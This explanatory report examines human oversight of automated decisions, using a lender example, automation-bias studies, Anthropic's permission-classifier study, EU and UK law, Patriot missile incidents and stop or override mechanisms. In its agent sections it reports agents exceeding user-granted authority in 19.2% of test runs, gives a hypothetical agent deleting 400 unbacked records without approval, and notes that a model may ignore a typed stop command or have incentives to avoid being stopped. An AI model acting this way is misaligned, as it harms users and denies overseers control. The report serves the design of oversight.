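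Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. AI support reduced reading workload by 44%, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI in diagnosis.

The trial supports moving second reviewers from low-risk cases to high-risk ones. It offers much less support for the lender's selective review, because a radiologist still read every mammogram, while nobody at the lender would look at the 9,330 unflagged applications. The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the examinations and how much from the help with detection. It covers one AI system in one country's programme, and the researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

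### What the machine's answer does to the reviewer

Reviewers are susceptible to automation bias and to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

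The direction of the effect is clear, but its size would probably be different in hospitals. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in real use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The gap also combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

A missing warning can mislead people too. In another study Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the result should worry a lender whose screen shows which applications the alarm did not flag.

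Knowing about AI does not make people immune to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, tested whether trained physicians remain vulnerable when they can choose whether to consult the AI. Sánchez reports that all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course. For one group, three of the six cases contained deliberate errors, and that group reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it could not show whether the course reduced the problem.

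Part of the problem may be that wrong advice misleads people whatever its source. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A second reviewer at the lender should therefore reach their own verdict before seeing the first reviewer's.

People also fail to use good advice. Goh and colleagues had 50 physicians work through complex written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. Physicians with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access didn't help more, but the physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

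Sánchez hypothesizes that the effort of checking explains much of this pattern. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked area, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. The hypothesis fits a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify.

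The same review reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. One reason is that software often generates the explanation after the prediction, as an approximation of what the model did. Sánchez notes that such explanations can change after a tiny change in the input, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

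If the effort of checking is what matters, an explanation should help most when it points to something the reviewer can look up. For example, a reviewer can check "The stated income is 900 euros higher than the payslip" against the payslip, but "High risk because of income pattern" gives them nothing to check.

### Designs that make reviewers think

One way to counter anchoring is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. Yan (2026) tested this in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigning 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge before seeing an AI recommendation, to judge after seeing it, or to work without AI. Both AI groups worked through 12 classroom scenarios, six of which came with a misleading recommendation.

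When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high for those who had judged first. They were also much less likely to copy the bad recommendation in full. When the advice was right, those who judged first did slightly worse. That difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a fairly large loss (the confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.60 to 1.13).

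That uncertainty matters to the lender because its system is right in 98% of all cases and 73% of flagged ones, so even a small loss of accuracy on the cases it gets right could cancel the gain on those it gets wrong. Judging first also takes longer. The lender might reserve it for large loans, and should run its own trial before using it more widely, since trainee teachers in written scenarios are very different from loan officers.

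The order can also influence the machine. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, examined 58 cases in which clinicians consulted an AI system either before or after forming their own diagnosis. The AI's answer contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it went first, and in 48% when it went second and had the clinician's input. A reviewer who mistakes such agreement for independent confirmation will be too confident. To get two separate opinions, the lender must also withhold the reviewer's first judgement from the system.

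Planted test cases can show whether reviewers are still paying attention. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information. The lender could add 20 applications with known wrong decisions to each reviewer's queue every month. A reviewer with the usual 60% catch rate would find about 12, and someone who found three would need help or a different role. The tests would take each reviewer 100 minutes a month. The software would have to keep the planted decisions from reaching applicants.

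The ICO also expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, without naming a number.

### Approval fatigue

An AI agent can ask for approval of a plan before it starts work, or of each action before it takes it. A plan lets the person judge where the work is heading, but the agent may later depart from it. A request to run one command shows exactly what the agent will do next, but often gives little indication of why. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person asked for approval is usually also the agent's user.

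Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files unless users chose otherwise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

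The difference between plans and permissions suggests that people engage with questions that seem worth answering. But users may reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness either. If the lender's reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 10,000 applications, they would change 218 decisions and approve the other 97.8%. DLA Piper similarly says that when reviewers override almost none of a system's decisions, the system may be excellent or the reviewers may rely on it too much.

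To test whether reviewers catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This difference is the best argument here for limiting how many approvals one person gives in a row, though Anthropic did not test such a limit.

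An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. On these figures, human review of every action would have added almost nothing to the classifier, because the testers refused only six commands that it would have allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, because it published the study to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. A full comparison would also count how many harmless commands each side blocked, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

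Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that the company's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

In auto mode, the classifier checks each action and blocks those it judges risky. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval. This is selective review, with people seeing the exceptions. Its weakness, like the lender's, is that nobody looks at a dangerous action the classifier fails to recognise. Even after Anthropic improved the classifier against synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, it missed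 7% of them. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Each of the lender's reviewers can examine 96 cases in an eight-hour day, so seven can clear 672. A day with 700 alarms leaves 28 cases unreviewed, and the team has almost no spare time to clear them later. With six reviewers, the backlog grows by 94 cases every day.

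The lender could hire someone, or raise the alarm's threshold and accept more missed errors. The six reviewers could also speed up to 4.3 minutes per case. The last option needs no extra money or management decision, so it is likely to happen by itself.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests that each engineer merged.

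The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The remaining human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed near 50%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. The company's reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention and to have approved the extra work with little scrutiny.

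The effect on code quality is harder to judge. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the problems that people would have caught, or much of the earlier human review had added little. But the measures cover short periods and miss many defects and longer-term maintenance problems. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, and the researchers could not randomly assign developers to use it.

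The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code review at 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. People other than the author reviewed a steady 80% or so of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from around 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

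*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The opposite was true of changes written by humans alone. A project would normally want to review code more carefully when the contributor doesn't know the codebase well, though these contributors' changes may have been smaller or safer.

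### When review counts in law

The quality of review is a legal question under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right has exceptions, including when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but in those two cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

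According to DLA Piper's summary, European data protection authorities have consistently held that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. The EDPS calls it "quasi-automation" when people formally decide but follow the system by default.

Selective review therefore leaves some refusals solely automated. Reviewers at the lender see 670 applications, and the other 9,330 get a decision that no person has examined. For refusals in that second group, the lender needs one of the exceptions and a way for the applicants to reach a person.

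The Court of Justice of the European Union widened the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. A lender that buys a score therefore can't assume that a loan officer's signature takes the decision outside the rule.

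Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act allows more solely automated decisions than Article 22 does, but people affected by a significant decision can still make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The ICO confirms that the Act's data protection provisions are now in force. Its guidance adds expectations that are not part of the statutory test, such as independent reviewers who can influence senior managers.

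The same problem arises in employment. California's law of 30 September 2026 concerns firing decisions that AI makes alone, and any rule of that kind needs a way to tell whether a manager made the decision or only clicked to approve it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced this question in April 2023, when it found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to cut off drivers suspected of fraud was little more than symbolic.

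A case from American health insurance shows how these tests might apply. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, described a system that compared patients' diagnoses with the tests and treatments on their bills. It marked mismatches for refusal, and a company doctor then signed off the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours at the lender's five minutes per case.

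Cigna objected that the software was a simple sorting tool that involved no AI, and that the reviews concerned payment for care patients had already received. European law did not apply to these claims, but neither objection would exempt such a system from Article 22, which covers automated processing of personal data with or without AI. An unexpected medical bill could well count as a significant effect. The doctors had the qualifications and formal authority to decide differently, but they knew nothing about the individual case, since nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. Their involvement would almost certainly not count as meaningful under the European and British tests.

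Slower reviews are harder to classify because neither the GDPR nor the British statute sets a minimum time. If the lender assigned ten people to review all 10,000 applications, they would have 29 seconds for each. A regulator would then have to ask which documents the reviewers opened, how often they changed a decision, and how many planted errors they caught.

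## How monitoring and review differ

Review and monitoring differ in what happens when the people overseeing the system do nothing. If a lender reviews its system's decisions, the decision letter to an applicant stays in the queue until someone approves it, whereas under monitoring it goes out unless someone steps in. In either case, the lender may employ the same people, show them the same screens and give them the same power to reverse a decision.

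Talk of humans and loops tends to hide the difference between monitoring and review. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without telling them what the human does. One question they would ask instead is whether the machine acts unless someone stops it, or only when someone instructs it to.

### Constitutive and corrective involvement

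Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their definitions on much the same question. They call a person's involvement constitutive if the process can't produce an effective decision without it, and corrective if the process produces decisions by default but the person could still prevent, change or override one, or alter the process itself. They compare the first kind of overseer, a human in the loop, to a gate, and the second, a human on the loop, to a switch.

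The difference between monitoring and review does not depend on how often the person steps in. A reviewer who approves 97.8% of letters is still a gate, because no letter goes out without the reviewer's decision. An overseer who reverses half of the decisions they look at is still a switch, because the system can act without the overseer's approval.

An overseer who watches a decision and deliberately leaves it alone does not affect it, unless it needed their approval. Baum and Laux still see value in this vigilance, because the overseer would have stopped a bad decision. The lender therefore has a reason to log which decisions an overseer examined and left alone, and which ones nobody opened.

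Corrective involvement comes in three modes, which differ in when the person acts.

| Mode | What the person does | Example at the lender | Can it change the decision at hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Watches in real time and can intervene at once | An officer stops a suspicious payment before the money leaves | Yes |
| Asynchronous | Examines past operation and corrects later behaviour | An analyst finds a fault in a weekly audit and asks for retraining | No |
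| Anticipatory | Sets limits before the system runs and revises them with experience | A manager caps the size of loan that the system may grant | No |

In the anticipatory mode, Baum and Laux count a limit as corrective involvement only if it concerns a particular deployment and someone can revise it while the system is in service. These conditions distinguish the anticipatory mode from ordinary design.

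The scheme does not clearly cover an overseer who reverses a single loan refusal a week after the letter went out. The reversal comes too late to count as synchronous oversight, and it corrects a past decision, whereas asynchronous oversight is aimed at future ones. Yet much of the lender's monitoring would consist of such reversals, and their value depends on how much of the harm can still be undone.

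### Cases near the line

On the levels-of-automation scale, a timed veto (level 6) is just one step more automated than required approval (level 5), but Baum and Laux think that step changes the kind of role the person has.

Suppose the lender asks seven reviewers to handle all 10,000 cases, but together they can examine only 672 a day. If every decision needs approval, 9,328 applicants are still waiting at the end of the day, whereas if letters go out unless a reviewer vetoes them within 24 hours, 9,328 go out unexamined. With enough reviewers to read every case in time, the two rules would produce the same letters, so a lender could use a timed veto for months and not notice the difference until it was short of staff.

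People may also experience the two rules differently. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment on identifying targets with drones, participants performed better and reported less stress and workload in the two more automated conditions than in the two less automated ones. Stress was slightly higher when they could only veto the drone's choice than when the drone needed their consent. One participant said they would "rather confirm first before the drone does."

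#### The Patriot missile system

The Patriot, an American air defence system, offers both arrangements. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Singh and Szajnfarber (2023) therefore class the operator as in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, said the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and poorly matched to the conditions. It would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare misidentification could kill friendly crews. The board called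 for a protocol with more operator "oversight and control."

The loss of the F-18 shows how easily a gate can fail. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with the Patriot system for more than 35 years, explains that after the Tornado incident, commanders had units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The system then couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status, which gave commanders a second look at each target.

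When radar interference produced a false missile track, the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and its missile hit the F-18. The director had in effect approved the engagement without knowing it. By the causal definition, this was constitutive involvement because the system couldn't have fired without the order, but nobody had used that step to decide whether to fire.

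An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board concluded that the director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and a product of hindsight.

The Air Force then allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to obtain it, and Hawley says the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. He accepts automatic operation against large numbers of incoming missiles, which could overwhelm human operators, provided crews have the expertise to know when to distrust the system.

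#### Batches, brakes and agents

Suppose the lender holds each day's letters until a supervisor has reviewed the batch. Baum and Laux call periodic review before release "synchronous with latency", which makes it corrective. They also say that a mandatory sign-off makes a person constitutive. The two statements conflict if the batch can't go out without the supervisor's signature.

Monitoring and review differ in what happens by default. The supervisor is monitoring if the letters go out at six o'clock unless she objects, and reviewing if they wait for her signature. But with one hour for 10,000 decisions, she has about a third of a second for each, so requiring her signature would do little to protect applicants.

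Emergency braking happens too fast for a driver to intervene. Baum and Laux count a person who can adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance as having an anticipatory role. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter on medical devices, uses the label "no control" for systems in which the user can't intervene in time. Both descriptions fit emergency braking, because a driver can adjust the settings before the journey but can't prevent a needless emergency stop during it.

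Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that an AI agent may ask for approval after the meaningful decision has already been made. Suppose the lender tells an agent to remove duplicate customer records. The agent deletes 400 records that have no backup without asking, then asks whether it may email a summary to the manager.

Whether this agent is under review therefore depends on the step. Baum and Laux make the same point about a car that needs confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. The lender has to ask whether each kind of step is under review, starting with those it can't undo.

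Zhu and Cai point out that asking for approval of every step can remove the benefit of delegating the work. Some software companies use reversibility to decide which steps need approval. Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation* describes a pause just before bulk or irreversible changes, such as deleting a dozen tasks. Magical's *Human intervention and review* recommends letting an agent act at once if catching a mistake within 24 hours would be soon enough. Both are product instructions, so they don't show how many mistakes customers catch.

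### Is mandatory approval a form of oversight?

Baum and Laux argue that a person who must approve every decision is not, in that role, an overseer. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Oversight means supervising a running process, and intervening when necessary to reduce its risks.
2. Someone who does this stands outside the chain of events that produces decisions by default, and can intervene without taking part in every decision.
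3. A person whose approval every decision needs is a necessary link in that chain.
4. Therefore approving decisions is not, as such, overseeing them.

Baum and Laux give the example of a person who clicks "approve" on everything without using any judgement, and so takes part in every decision but reduces no risk. They also say that, on the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, it matters only whether a human was present, whereas under Article 14 of the AI Act it matters whether the overseer was effective. A well-run corrective arrangement may therefore protect people better than a formal approval. The two articles differ less in practice, because data protection authorities already require human involvement under Article 22 to be meaningful.

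The second premise is the weak point. The example of the thoughtless approver shows that mandatory approval is not enough for oversight, but a reviewer who reads the file and reverses a wrongful refusal does reduce risk. Baum and Laux can exclude that reviewer only if their definition of oversight requires the overseer to stand outside the chain, and other definitions don't require this. Gaube and colleagues define oversight by whether a person deliberately reduces the risk of harm, which a careful reviewer does. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe a human in the loop as oversight embedded in the decision process. *LATTICE*, a design for controlling autonomous AI operations, includes explicit approval before execution among its oversight modes.

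Article 14 is another counterexample, because its rule that two people must confirm a remote biometric match comes under the heading of human oversight. Baum and Laux say they aren't trying to interpret the Act's terms, so the rule doesn't refute them, but it shows that European lawmakers use "oversight" more broadly than Baum and Laux do.

Whether a reviewer is outside the process also depends on where one draws the process's boundary. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector. A manager can treat the line and the inspector as two parts, with the inspector overseeing the line, or as a single system with a human in the loop. The lender's reviewer is likewise outside the process that computes a decision but inside the one that issues a letter. Baum and Laux acknowledge that the classification depends on which process one has in mind.

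Chiodo and colleagues draw the line differently, by how far a person can influence the content of the output. If the person can only accept or stop the machine's output, they call the arrangement "trivial monitoring", even though Baum and Laux would call the person constitutive when acceptance is required. If the machine hands over to a person who chooses between different outputs, they call it an "endpoint action". The lender needs to consider both whether the reviewer's acceptance is required and how far the reviewer can influence the output, because a reviewer who can block a wrongful refusal but can't grant the loan leaves the applicant without a decision.

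Baum and Laux address the objection that the same person often approves decisions and oversees the system. They reply that one person can hold both roles, but the roles remain distinct. At the lender, a reviewer acts as a gate when they approve a letter, and as an overseer when they notice that the system keeps misreading payslips and have it stopped. Combining the roles creates a conflict, because someone who helps run a process has less critical distance from it and is exposed to automation bias.

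When nobody else could do the job, they suggest that the organisation either add an independent overseer who looks at overall patterns or legal compliance, or build software that shows reviewers where their judgement departs from an independent benchmark. They concede that neither removes the conflict.

This reply makes the dispute matter less in practice. Careful review can reasonably count as oversight of individual decisions, but a lender can't cite 10,000 approvals as proof that anyone is overseeing the system or the reviewers.

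### What each arrangement costs

Review needs far more labour than monitoring. According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, earlier studies found that one operator could control four or five unmanned vehicles when the automation needed the operator's consent. The number rose sharply only under management by exception, where the automation proceeds unless the operator objects.

To compare the costs at the lender, suppose it either reviews all 10,000 decisions or sends every letter at once and has staff check the 670 alarms afterwards. Let e be the error rate and H the harm from one error. Review catches a share d_r of the errors, and monitoring catches a share d_m. When monitoring catches an error, only a share r of the harm is still reversible. Review costs c per decision, and monitoring costs m. The expected loss per decision is then

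review: c + e × H × (1 − d_r)

monitoring: m + e × H × (1 − r × d_m).

Review is better when its loss is smaller, which means when

e × H × (d_r − r × d_m) > c − m.

At the lender, e is 0.02, d_r is 0.60 and c is 5 euros. The alarm flags 90% of errors, and the staff who check alarms catch 60% of those, so d_m is 0.54. The 670 checks cost 3,350 euros, or 0.335 euros for each of the 10,000 decisions.

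| Share of harm still reversible (r) | Harm per error above which full review wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,888 euros |
| 0.9 | 2,046 euros |
| 0.5 | 707 euros |
| 0.1 | 427 euros |
| 0 | 389 euros |

When r falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the threshold falls by almost 80%, even though staff skill and alarm accuracy stay the same. Reversibility can therefore determine whether monitoring or review is the better choice. It can also differ between decisions by the same system. A wrongful refusal may do an applicant little harm if the lender corrects it the next morning, while money paid to a fraudster is probably gone. The lender therefore has more reason to hold payments than refusals.

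But the lender can also choose selective review and hold only the flagged cases. This costs no more than checking them afterwards and catches the same errors before they do harm. It is better than monitoring whenever some harm is irreversible, unless the wait is expensive. Full review is better than selective review only when the harm exceeds 3,888 euros per error, whatever the value of r. The lower thresholds in the table therefore matter only to a lender that can't hold the flagged cases.

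The formula leaves out the cost of delay. If waiting for full review costs 1 euro per decision on average, the threshold at r = 0.9 rises from 2,046 to about 2,485 euros. For the Patriot, delay can matter more than anything else. A missile that hits a friendly aircraft does irreversible harm, but so does an enemy missile that lands while the crew waits for authorisation, so irreversibility favours review only when waiting is reasonably safe.

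Wrongful reversals weaken the case for full review even more. At r = 0.9, full review prevents harm equivalent to about 23 more errors a day than monitoring, but it also adds 93 wrongful reversals. If a wrongful reversal does as much harm as one of the system's own errors, full review is worse than monitoring at any value of H. At r = 0.1, it can still be better, but only above about 2,900 euros per error.

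The formula also relies on average catch rates, which can mislead when many errors share one cause. Suppose a faulty data feed understates the income of 500 applicants. If the reviewers rely on the same feed, they may approve all 500 wrongful refusals, even though they catch 60% of errors on average. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that an AI critic doesn't provide independent verification of another agent's work if both see the same misleading context.

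People can also come to share a system's blind spots. Baum and Laux imagine an intensive-care clinician who has used a warning system for so long that it has shaped their sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can overrule the system but may no longer be able to judge the risk independently of it. If the lender's reviewers had the same problem, a jump in the refusal rate might still reveal the faulty feed, so the lender should monitor the totals even if it reviews every decision.

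## Override: what overruling or stopping a system requires

An overseer who spots a bad decision through monitoring or review still has to be able to do something about it. In an override, a person sets aside, changes, reverses or halts what the system decided or is doing. People can do this only if the organisation has built and tested the means in advance.

### Five kinds of override

| Act | Example at the lender | AI Act, Article 14(4) | What it needs |
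|---|---|---|---|
| Disregarding an output | A loan officer ignores a proposed refusal and decides from the file | (d) | An output that has no effect until someone uses it |
| Changing an output | A reviewer cuts a proposed loan from 20,000 to 12,000 euros | (d) | A way to edit the decision before it takes effect |
| Reversing an output already in effect | A manager withdraws last week's refusal and offers the loan | (d) | A record of the old decision and a way to undo or offset its effects |
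| Pausing the system | An analyst holds all letters for an hour while checking a data feed | (e) | A queue that keeps the waiting work, and a safe way to resume |
| Shutting the system down | The lender takes the system out of service | (e) | A safe state and another way to decide applications |

The last two abilities on the Act's list, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, are points (d) and (e). Point (d) covers particular cases and outputs. "Override" there seems to mean replacing one output with another, which is narrower than the usual sense. Point (e) covers the running system and names a "stop" button as one way to halt it.

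A system could satisfy this wording and still leave its overseers badly equipped. Reversing an output doesn't always reverse its consequences. For example, an applicant wrongly refused a loan may already have taken a more expensive one elsewhere. Point (e) does not distinguish a pause from a shutdown or mention restarting the system. Neither point limits how long an override may take.

The lender needs to be able to overrule single decisions and to stop the whole system. Suppose a fault makes half of a day's 10,000 decisions wrong. Reviewing them one at a time would take 833 hours, and the reviewers would still miss 2,000 of the 5,000 errors. An analyst who paused the system at ten in the morning would prevent most of the errors. But pausing the whole system to correct one refusal would needlessly delay thousands of applicants.

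### What makes a system controllable

Controllability is the property of an AI system that lets someone intervene in how it functions. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, calls it a technical prerequisite of human oversight and sets two conditions. The system must represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

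The lender's system could meet either condition without the other. If staff can see refusals climbing on a dashboard but have no way to stop them, they can observe the system but not control it. If they have a stop button but the dashboard lags by a day, they can't see what the system is doing in time to know when to press the button.

In the specification, a control point is a part of the system's interface, such as a software function or a physical switch, where someone can apply control. The span of control is the set of control points that serve a particular purpose. Control is effective only if it works as intended, uses the correct span and has acceptable side effects. To hold back letters, the lender's staff need the switch on the mail queue. Restarting the model would not stop letters already in the queue from going out.

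The specification treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI work and one that makes control possible. The controller may be a person or another external agent, so a system could meet the specification without a human overseer. The specification also warns that designers can't identify every state of a deep-learning system in advance. A stop mechanism that works only in states the designers foresaw could therefore fail in the unusual conditions where it is needed.

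### A stop that doesn't rely on the model

The easiest way to tell an AI agent to stop is to type the command into the chat, but the model then processes it as more text, alongside the task and everything it has read so far. The model may not receive the message until it has finished a long series of actions, or it may receive it and continue anyway. A separate command path, such as a switch in the software that runs the agent, avoids both problems.

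The command also has to take effect outside the model. Zhu and Cai call the software around a model its harness, which includes its tools, credentials, approval gates and limits. The lender can enforce a stop in the harness, or in the services that the agent uses, in several ways:

- Revoking the agent's credentials makes other systems reject its requests. The agent may keep running, but it can no longer move money or open files. A session that it opened earlier may stay valid for a while, so the lender has to end open sessions too.
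- Blocking actions at a gateway between the agent and its tools is more selective. The lender can block payments and still let the agent read records. This fails if the agent has any route around the gateway.
- Killing the process ends the program itself. Many servers restart crashed programs automatically, though, and a command that the agent has already sent to another system will still run.

Blocking an agent's actions is easier when it works through an API, an interface for structured requests between programs, than when it operates a screen with a simulated mouse. Zhu and Cai explain that a structured request names the operation and its details, so the receiving service can check who is calling, apply its rules and record the request. A click at a point on a screen does not name the operation or its details.

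An instruction such as "don't delete anything without my approval" offers much weaker protection than denying an agent permission to delete files. Without that permission, the agent can't delete them, however it interprets its instructions. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of test runs. This figure comes from a blog's summary of the research and depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose. Restricting permissions matters even more if training or planning gives a system an incentive to avoid being stopped.

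### Who may stop the system, and who may restart it

Someone overseeing a system needs the authority to stop it as well as a way to do so. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the British exams regulator that used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

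Software also has to check that a command comes from someone with authority. Otherwise an angry customer could halt all lending, or an attacker who had caused a fault could switch the system back on. The login for the stop switch should run separately from the systems it stops, or a fault in those systems could lock everyone out of the switch.

The lender has good reason to make stopping easier than restarting. It might let any reviewer pause the system but require two managers to restart it. Suppose each delayed application costs 1 euro and each wrong decision does 100 euros of harm. A fault that raises errors from 2 to 50 per 100 decisions adds 4,800 euros of harm, while delaying those 100 applications costs 100 euros. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above about 2%, provided the lender repairs the system before deciding the delayed applications. Requiring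 proof of a fault before anyone could pause the system would be far too strict.

### Halting in a safe state

ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. The safe state depends on what the system does. A factory drill can usually just stop, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is in great danger. AESIA gives the example of a smart insulin pump. If the pump stopped, the patient would get no insulin, so its safe state might be a preset low dose and an alarm.

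At the lender, a safe state would mean that no letters or payments go out and that pending applications stay intact. Refusing everyone until further notice would also prevent bad loans, but it would harm thousands of applicants. The ISO/IEC specification includes a lending example in which an AI system overestimates the risk and wrongly blocks a loan, and it describes this as a failure that doesn't put the system in an unsafe state. That may be true for the lender's finances, but an applicant who needed the money would surely call the refusal an unwanted consequence.

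Stopping halfway through a step can cause harm too. If the software halts after paying out a loan but before recording the payment, it may pay again when it restarts. Engineers prevent this with atomic operations, which happen completely or not at all. The stop procedure then finishes or cancels the current operation and starts no new ones.

Applicants still need decisions while the AI system is stopped. If the lender's seven reviewers had to handle every application, as under full review, more than 9,000 would be waiting after one day. The lender could keep an older, rule-based system ready for small loans and give urgent cases to staff. Without a fallback like this, managers will hesitate to stop the AI system even when they suspect a serious fault.

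### Undoing what the system has done

Stopping a system does not undo the decisions it has already made. A rollback undoes them by restoring the records to an earlier state, which requires a copy saved before the fault. But restoring all the records to their nine o'clock state would also erase every correct decision and customer repayment since then. The lender therefore has to use its log to pick out only the decisions the fault affected.

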